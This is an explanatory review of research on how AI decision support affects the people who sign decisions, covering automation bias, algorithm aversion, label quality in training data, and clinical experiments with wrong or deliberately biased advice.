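# How AI decision support affects the judgement and learning of the people responsible for the decision

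## What is AI decision support, and what does the responsible person do?

AI decision support is a system that gives a prediction, a classification or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. For example, a doctor in an intensive care unit may be treating a patient with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. The doctor can give intravenous fluids, start a drug that raises blood pressure, or remove fluid that the patient received earlier, and each of these can do harm. Software uses the patient's vital signs and laboratory results to recommend a treatment plan. The doctor weighs the recommendation against what the team already knows, then enters and signs an order, and is accountable if the order proves wrong.

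For sepsis treatment, this is still a research scenario. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts already decide have kept such recommenders out of practice. Prison authorities in Catalonia, however, use the same form of decision support daily. Their system, RisCanvi, estimates how likely an inmate is to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the official is given this estimate and two buttons, one to validate it and one to modify it.

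The prison official is a "human in the loop", a person who must confirm, change or reject the system's output before it takes effect. Human oversight is the wider duty to watch the system, notice its faults and step in, whether or not anyone reviews each case. Laws and policy recommendations treat the person's presence as a safeguard against wrong or biased output. Agudo and colleagues point out that this safeguard works only if the person has the skill, motivation and time to interpret the output and can disagree with it.

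### When the advice arrives

The person can receive the system's output at different points in the decision. With concurrent advice, they see it together with the case, as the RisCanvi official does. Agudo and colleagues found that this is the usual sequence in public offices. They note that the official then never states a judgement of their own, and only adjusts or approves the system's. The system's estimate may then act as an anchor, a starting value that people adjust too little.

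When the system acts as a second reader, the person studies the case and commits to an answer before seeing the system's, and may then revise it. Any disagreement is visible because there are two answers to compare.

In triage, the system sorts cases before anyone looks at them. Emergency departments, for example, can use models that forecast which patients will deteriorate and flag them for attention. According to Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians often complain about flags for patients who are irrelevant or already being watched. Missed cases are harder to notice, because when the system ranks a sick patient low, the doctor sees no recommendation to reject. The error is found only if someone checks on that patient anyway.

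Most experiments study the second-reader sequence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice. In 20 of them, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice, and in four they saw the advice with the case (some studies did both). Researchers collect a first answer because without one they cannot tell whether the advice changed anything. But public offices tend to use the reverse order. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay participants, who carry no professional responsibility for the answer.

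### Four outcomes, and how to count them

When advice is simply right or wrong, and the person either follows or rejects it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. Advice counts as right when it matches the ground truth label, the answer recorded as correct for that case. The label can be wrong, and a doctor who correctly overrules advice that matches a wrong label is counted as under-reliant.

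Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A high rate of correct decisions is not enough to show this ability. Someone who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, with no under-reliance, but will have followed every one of the system's mistakes. Accepting everything may be the best policy available to a person who cannot tell good advice from bad, but that person provides no safeguard against the system's errors.

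Several common measures miss this distinction. One is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the advice. RisCanvi users disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, and fewer than one in five of the inmates it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures suggest rubber-stamping but don't establish it, because the agreement figure does not separate the high-risk estimates from the rest or show how many of the accepted estimates an attentive official should have changed. The switch rate, the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice, has a similar weakness, since a switch can make the answer better or worse.

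A better pair of measures, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, uses only the cases where the person and the system initially disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the advice after starting out wrong when the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their answer after starting out right when the advice was wrong. Both measures exclude cases of initial agreement because the match may be a coincidence.

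For numerical estimates, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a graded measure, weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a person guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives the advice "163 pounds", and settles on 152. The person moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight on advice is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it entirely. The formula does not include the quality of the advice, so it measures how much the person relied on the advice, but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

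### Trust is not reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of 57 clinicians, 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill ones. Such surveys are useful, but they measure an attitude, which can differ from how much people rely on the system in practice.

Participants' trust in an AI assistant differed sharply from their reliance on it in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). In one experiment, participants who had received feedback on an unhelpful assistant's answers rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust followed the AI more often, but trust accounted for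 only about 18% of the variation in agreement. Even that figure is doubtful, because the correlation was negative within each explanation group.

The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) used AI heavily even though they complained of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. The paper's explanation is that trust follows from judgements about competence, while reliance depends more on social ease, because turning to a human expert has social barriers that turning to a machine does not. Interviews can suggest this mechanism but can't show how strong it is.

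Even in studies of behaviour, whether people appear to resist algorithms can depend on the measure. Participants in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, which suggests resistance, but they agreed with both equally often.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Research on over-reliance began largely in aviation. By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating routes and diagnosing faults. To study automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of such aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself, and it produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system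 gave no alert. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong directive without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that isolates both. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that prompted them about events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them six times and gave a wrong directive six times. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the screen. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting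 it at about 81% when it was 94%.

Over-reliance is an outcome, and automation bias is one of its causes. It can also occur without automation bias, as when a doctor checks everything carefully but still follows wrong advice.

Research on forecasting raised a different worry. Studies since the 1950s had shown that statistical formulas usually predict better than human experts, but that people often prefer the experts anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) investigated why. In the first study, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate a statistical model was, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonuses for ten further forecasts would depend entirely on their own predictions or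 entirely on the model's.

The model predicted the students' success far better than the participants did. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with actual success, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make mistakes reduced confidence in it in every study that tested this, while seeing a person make larger mistakes mostly did not change confidence in the person.

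Logg and colleagues then reported what looks like the opposite. Their participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from earlier participants. The average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. The same preference appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. Researchers in the field who were asked to predict the attraction result expected aversion to the algorithm.

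The experiments differed in several respects, but some of the differences can be ruled out as the main explanation. The all-or-nothing bet does not produce aversion by itself. Logg and colleagues used one of Dietvorst's tasks with the same bet, gave participants no information about past performance, and found that 88% chose the algorithm over another participant. The figure fell to 66% when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, so confidence in oneself matters. But it cannot fully explain the aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found aversion when the alternative to the model was a stranger's judgement. The remaining explanation is seeing the algorithm err. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no results, either preferred the model or were indifferent. People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm until they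 see it make mistakes.

Where a professional falls on this range should depend partly on the feedback the job provides. A manager who rejects an applicant never learns how that applicant would have performed, so they can't find out whether the rejection was a mistake. Expertise also matters, as Logg and colleagues found when they tested 70 national security professionals. These professionals gave little weight to advice from any source and, when given algorithmic advice, forecast less accurately than lay people. Both failures occur in medicine. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians accepted wrong recommendations and some dismissed alerts. Trust sometimes collapsed after visible errors, even when the system was performing as expected.

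Later meta-analyses suggest that asking whether people like or dislike algorithms in general is a poorly framed question. A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a slight average aversion to algorithms, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think this aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Neither meta-analysis applies directly to someone who must sign a decision about another person.

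### What "improves performance" can mean

A claim that a system improves performance is incomplete without a baseline, which could be the person working alone or the AI working alone. The result is augmentation if the person with AI outperforms the person alone, and synergy if the person with AI also outperforms the AI alone.

Skitka's experiment shows how far these can diverge. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, and students without it to 83.68, so the aid improved performance. But the aid was right on 88 events, so a student who always followed it would have scored 88, and the extra two-thirds of an event is too small to establish synergy. An employer choosing whether to install such an aid would care about the five-point gain, while one choosing whether to keep a person in the loop would care about the two-thirds of a point.

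The five-point gain is the net result of two larger effects. Where the aid was right, it added about 11 correct responses. On the 12 events where it failed, students gave, by subtraction, about 5.6 correct responses with the aid and 11.8 without it, a loss of about six. Unaided students found those 12 events easy, which makes the loss about as large as it could be. The net result therefore depends on how often the aid fails. If the students had kept behaving the same way, about 20 failures in 100 events would have cancelled the gain.

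## How do the system's training data shape its advice?

Skitka programmed the aid in her experiment to fail on 12 events. Systems in hospitals and public offices, by contrast, learn from past cases, and many of their failures result from how people chose and labelled those cases.

To build, for example, a system that looks for cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), developers collect old mammograms and attach a ground truth label to each, such as "malignant" or "benign". During training, the model produces an answer for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to bring the answers closer to the labels. The developers hold back some labelled images to test the finished model. They also choose a cut-off score, above which the system circles a suspicious area on the radiologist's screen.

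The model never has access to the patient's actual condition. Training brings its answers closer to the labels, and testing measures how often those answers match other labels, usually from the same source. A model that has learned a mistake from its labels therefore scores higher for repeating it.

### Where faults enter the data

The most obvious fault in training data is wrong labels. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) cites research that estimates diagnostic errors occur in 10% to 20% of cases. Radiologists who study the same images and records often reach different conclusions, and for many conditions no later test settles who was right.

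Records also go out of date. A model trained on old cases reflects the equipment, treatments and definitions of their time, and it may not be updated automatically when these change. When Lebovitz and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2019, US developers had to submit a "frozen" model for approval, and every later improvement required a new submission.

Some groups may be rare in the training data or missing from it, and an overall accuracy figure can hide the system's errors about them. If a group makes up 5% of the test cases, a system can be wrong about half of its members and lose only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. A language model's advice also depends on the people who judge its answers during training. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a version of GPT-3 that learned from the preferences of 40 contractors. Its developers acknowledged that the contractors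 did not represent everyone the model would affect.

Training data have a less visible fault when they record outcomes only for the cases people chose to act on. A parole board can find out whether a released prisoner reoffends, but not whether a prisoner it kept in prison would have. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect have it. A model trained only on biopsied patients has few examples of the cancers doctors failed to suspect, the cases where advice would be most useful.

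Developers can fill gaps in the training data by treating "no recorded problem" as "no problem", but this gives missed cases the wrong label. A patient who never returns may have been diagnosed correctly, recovered despite a wrong diagnosis, or got worse. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars described by Högberg and colleagues has a similar flaw. Researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had an earlier image without it, so some fresh craters are probably labelled "not fresh".

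### Random and systematic errors

Some label errors are random, such as when a tired radiologist clicks the wrong box. If these errors are unrelated to anything in the image, the correct label is still the most common one among similar cases, and the model can learn the right pattern from enough cases.

A model reproduces the systematic errors in its training data. If radiologists regularly overlook one kind of tumour, they label images of it "benign", and the model learns to do the same. More data from the same source only adds more examples of the mistake. The model's advice will then be wrong in the same way each time, and people who use it may learn the error themselves.

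A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system chooses between two options and agrees with its test labels in 95 cases out of 100. Suppose also that the labels are right in 85 of them, which is what to expect if labels are about as reliable as ordinary diagnoses. The system is correct when it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong one. Its true accuracy depends on where its five disagreements fall:

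- If all five fall on wrong labels, the system is correct in 85 + 5 = 90 cases.
- If all five fall on right labels, it is correct in 85 − 5 = 80 cases.
- If it disagrees with wrong labels exactly as often as with right ones, so that disagreement and label error are independent, its accuracy is (0.95 × 0.85) + (0.05 × 0.15) = 0.815, or 81.5%.

If 85% of the labels used to test a system are correct, a system that agrees with 95% of the labels is right between 80% and 90% of the time. To narrow that range, someone has to check the labels against better evidence.

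In the example, the system disagreed with only five labels, so it must have reproduced at least 10 of the 15 wrong ones. It could not do this on new cases if the label errors were random, because nothing in the image would indicate which labels were wrong. Most of the errors must therefore follow a pattern that the system has learned. A system that was always right would agree with only 85% of these labels, so a buyer comparing scores would reject it.

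### Five tools in one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues saw buyers encounter this problem. For 11 months they followed the radiology department of a large US hospital as it evaluated five AI tools. They observed 31 meetings and interviewed the managers, most of whom were also practising radiologists.

The managers began with the published scores, usually the AUC, or area under the curve. For a tool that detects a disease, this is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect tool has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The brain tumour tool had a comparable measure of how well its outlines matched those drawn by experts.

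| Tool | Reported score | Source of the labels | After the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' assessments | Moved forward |
| Sorting of chest X-rays by urgency | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Moved forward |
| Outlining of brain tumours | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a specialist | Moved forward |
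| Cancer in mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Unclear |
| Cancer in breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory results, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |

The hospital then tried each tool on cases of its own, and none met expectations. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline "takes half the scalp with it".

The managers first suspected that the tools had learned different standards from the hospital's. They then looked at how their own experts had labelled the trial cases, and lost some confidence in those labels too. For the brain tumour tool, the hospital had relied on one senior specialist's labels. When the managers looked at one of that specialist's outlines, they disagreed about how to draw it. "I have no idea how good we [experts] are," said a manager assessing the bone age tool.

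Lebovitz and colleagues do not report the trial scores, and a mismatch between a tool's output and the hospital's label could mean that the tool was wrong, that the label was wrong, or that both were acceptable under different standards. The study therefore provides limited evidence about the tools themselves. It provides stronger evidence that the published scores had given the managers little information about how the tools would perform in their own hospital.

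Lebovitz and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Know-what is knowledge that people can write down, such as the diagnosis "malignant". Know-how is the practised skill of reaching a sound judgement in a particular case. Radiologists use know-how when they compare a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, consider the medical history, and order another kind of scan if they are unsure. The training label records only their conclusion.

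In the mammogram study, the radiologists did not look at earlier images, so that they and the tool would have the same information. The hospital's managers considered it malpractice to skip that step in practice. The tool's reported lead over radiologists, 0.11 in AUC, is therefore weak evidence that it would beat radiologists working normally. Better labels would not have solved this problem, because the tool looked at only a single mammogram. Its labels were already biopsy results, which are much firmer than an expert's opinion.

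Three tools moved forward anyway, for reasons that had little to do with their scores. The managers thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be better. The chest tool would only reorder the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image, so managers could accept false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases.

### What curation improves and what it hides

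Curation means selecting, checking and correcting data before training or testing. In expert adjudication, several experts label each case and settle their disagreements. This removes many random slips, but it can't remove a mistake that all the experts learned in their own training. A case on which five experts agreed also gets the same kind of label as one that split them three to two, so information about which cases were hard doesn't reach the model or its users.

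Filtering the data rightly removes some cases, such as duplicates and unreadable images. Removing ambiguous cases is riskier because the system is then tested on easier cases than it will face in use. Suppose a system is right in 95% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous ones, and one case in five is ambiguous. Its accuracy on all cases is 88%. If the developers drop the ambiguous cases, they can report 95%, but doctors will still see such cases and want advice on them most.

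Högberg and colleagues collect real examples of this. Unclear labelling in dermatology can make a system look more accurate than it is. In magnetic resonance imaging, undocumented processing had made a public dataset artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. Another group trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy, which rose to 92% when they merged the types into five and retrained it. Both sets of labels are correct, but someone choosing a landing site may need a distinction that the merger removed. The managers in Lebovitz's hospital made a similar choice when they relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the chest tool would move up the queue.

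### Assistants built on vetted sources

Curation can also mean restricting a system to trusted sources. The best-known example is OpenEvidence, a language-model assistant for clinicians. Its cofounder, Daniel Nadler, has said that the company trained the system only on material it could lawfully use, at first from US government agencies and later from licensed journals. The review *OpenEvidence* notes that the benefits depend on whether such claims are true.

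Two comparisons from June 2026 reached opposite results. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival specialist tool in a study by researchers at NYU Langone. Part of that study used public test questions that may have been in the general models' training data, and other AI models graded the answers. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and 12 physicians graded those answers.

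In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real queries without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. Its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by about 25 percentage points on accuracy and about 39 on source quality. But OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it.

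In each study, the real queries came from users of the kind of tool that performed better. The NYU questions came from users of a hospital's version of ChatGPT, and the other set came from users of OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues point out that clinicians may take different problems to each tool. Neither study isolates the effect of vetted sources, because the products differ in many other ways and the general models in the second study could search the web.

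Smaller comparisons also show no clear advantage for the specialist tools. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found no significant benefit from two medical systems that look up literature before answering. One suggested reason is that evidence on rare diseases is scarce and hard to retrieve. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT-4o, an older general model, was fully accurate 2.5 times as often as OpenEvidence, but the range of uncertainty included almost no difference.

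Good sources can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested an assistant that showed physicians the source behind each answer. Physicians relied more on advice when the source appeared to support it, whether the advice was correct or not.

### Can users judge the quality of the data?

If developers showed users a system's training data, users might adjust how much they rely on the system according to the data's quality. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested part of this idea with 430 people and a mock system for recognising emotions in faces. Participants saw a sample of its supposed training data, in which either all the labels were correct or half were wrong. They rated the data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale when all the labels were correct,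 and those who found the data more credible trusted the system more.

Some participants then saw the system classify two white people's faces correctly and two Black people's faces incorrectly. Credible training data no longer increased these participants' belief in the system's competence, but it still increased their stated willingness to follow its output despite the visible bias.

The experiment measured attitudes, and its labels were unusually easy to check. Anyone can see that a smiling face labelled "sad" is a mistake, but few people could spot a wrong label on a mammogram. Developers also choose which sample to show.

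A simpler option is to disclose how accurate the system is. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) gave 545 people transcripts of a 1950s television game in which three contestants claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right in one, two or three of the five.

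When people weren't told how accurate the AI was, they switched from their first guesses between 22% and 25% of the time, whatever its accuracy. They expected it to be right about 60% of the time in every condition. The most accurate AI improved their accuracy by about ten points. The least accurate, which was right 20% of the time when random guessing would be right 33% of the time, left them five points less accurate than their first guesses.

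Among people who learned that the adviser was right only 20% of the time, switching fell to 14% and the loss disappeared. But the benefit of disclosure is less certain than this suggests, because the informed group finished at 25% accuracy and the uninformed group at 26%. Disclosure looks helpful only when each group's final accuracy is compared with the accuracy of its first guesses, and the informed group had started lower, apparently by chance.

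In these experiments the disclosed accuracy was true. The hospital's managers had a harder problem, because a tool with a high score could still perform worse than they expected. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) included such tools in its design. Its 330 participants faced 30 decisions about skin cancer, loans and fake hotel reviews, and could make each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. A third of the poor systems still had a high accuracy rating, because their weakness was in their data.

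When participants saw no ratings, they learned little about how common poor systems were, even though they got feedback after every decision. They delegated too little when three of the ten systems were poor and too much when nine were.

Showing people the accuracy rating helped them choose better systems but did not change how often they delegated. They made about 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten when the pool had three poor systems and about 0.8 more when it had six, but there was no clear gain when it had nine. This is partly because a high rating is a less reliable sign of a good system when more systems are poor. When three are poor, seven of the eight with a high rating are good, but when nine are poor, only one of the four is.

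A final group of 30 people could choose between nine poor systems and one good one, and saw ratings for accuracy and data quality that together identified the good one with certainty. They almost always avoided the poor systems, but delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Because they made the rest themselves, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but their experiment does not distinguish between these reasons.

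## What happens to people's judgement when the advice is wrong?

The person using a system usually can't tell in advance which of its recommendations will be wrong. Suppose a doctor is reading a chest X-ray and the software suggests pneumonia, but the patient has heart failure. The doctor may find a cloudy patch that pneumonia would explain and stop looking before checking the size of the heart. Or the doctor may examine the whole image but start from pneumonia and ask only whether there is enough reason to abandon it, which is a form of anchoring. The suggestion can also change how the doctor reads ambiguous evidence, so a haze that could be fluid or infection looks like infection.

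According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed the reduced search to how people allocate attention. Paying less attention to a task that a reliable system is handling can be sensible, because checking takes time that other patients need, but it makes people less likely to catch the system's errors.

Anchoring and biased reading are harder to observe, because they affect how people interpret evidence they have already seen. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* offers some evidence from a dermatology experiment. In it, 46 physicians answered questions alone, then saw an assistant's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. When physicians judged that no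 source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they judged that at least one source supported it, they kept their own in 8 of 23.

Some of those sources may really have appeared to support the wrong answer and misled the physicians. Physicians who were already inclined to accept the answer may also have read its sources more generously. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the physicians judged the sources after seeing the answer.

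### Acting on false advice

The commission errors that Skitka observed in a simulated cockpit also occur in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

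In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
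|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but they probably overstate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, and part of each gap may come from the right suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the 12 in 40 cases here, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

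In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians were given descriptions, chest X-rays and laboratory results for patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

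*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the study, points out that a similar bias could arise by accident, for example if doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in the women in the training data.

Unaided, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reports that most of the fall came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used. With the heat map, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1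 points, and the difference between the two declines could easily be due to chance.

If a fraction *b* of patients received biased predictions and the rest received standard ones, the average change in accuracy based on these figures would be 2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b*. This is zero when *b* is about 0.2, so biased predictions for one patient in five would cancel the benefit for the other four. This rough estimate assumes that clinicians would react to each kind of prediction as they did in the experiment, where half the predictions were biased.

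### Missing what the system did not flag

A system can also mislead people by leaving something out. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme as they examined 60 mammograms. The readers first worked without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same images with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas and gave each a score.

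The system had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms. The median reader caught 71% of these cancers (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) when using the system. The readers could evidently recognise many of these cancers, and the system had left the area unmarked rather than making a false statement about it.

The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation. On the missed cancers, readers fixed their gaze on the image 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Taib, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), attributes the undetected cancers to this reduced search. But the gaze rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by almost half. Reduced search may still be responsible, because an average across the whole image could hide a neglected area. Or readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because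 the system had not marked it.

The system raised false alarms on 14 mammograms of healthy women, yet surprisingly, readers cleared more of these women with the AI than without it, 39% against 21%. One reason may be that readers took a low score from the system as reassurance. In an example from *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the system marked three areas on a normal mammogram but gave them scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on that image when working alone, but only two did so with the AI.

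Readers recalled fewer women for further tests when they used the AI, on both sets of mammograms. A general reluctance to recall could explain part of both results, and so could the order of the sessions, since every reader worked without the AI first. The researchers chose a test set with many AI errors, so the 32-point fall doesn't indicate how many cancers a real screening programme would miss.

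Omission errors deserve particular attention because later steps are less likely to correct them. If a reader recalls a woman unnecessarily, further tests will usually show that she is healthy. But a woman whose cancer is missed may not be checked again until her next screening or until she has symptoms.

### A trial with physicians trained to use AI

In the experiments with radiologists and hospital clinicians, the advice appeared whether or not people wanted it. Qazi and colleagues made it optional in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, should have been well prepared, because they had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

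The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, using conventional medical resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with clinically significant errors deliberately added for three of the six patients. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

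Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

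Performance probably fell by more than the average on the cases with errors, because only half of the cases contained them. If performance on the other half was unaffected, the adjusted fall on the cases with errors was about 28 points. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), which is consistent with good answers on some cases and poor answers on others.

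The trial is good evidence that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. As Sánchez points out, it can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. There was also no group without advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

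Studies that plant errors also can't measure how often physicians adopt a model's conclusions in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for this by comparing the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the physicians would have caught mistakes, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the physicians.

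### Is the effect specific to AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected to the interpretation of Qazi's trial, arguing that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. If the objection is right, the trial shows that physicians are vulnerable to bad advice, but not that they are especially deferential to machines.

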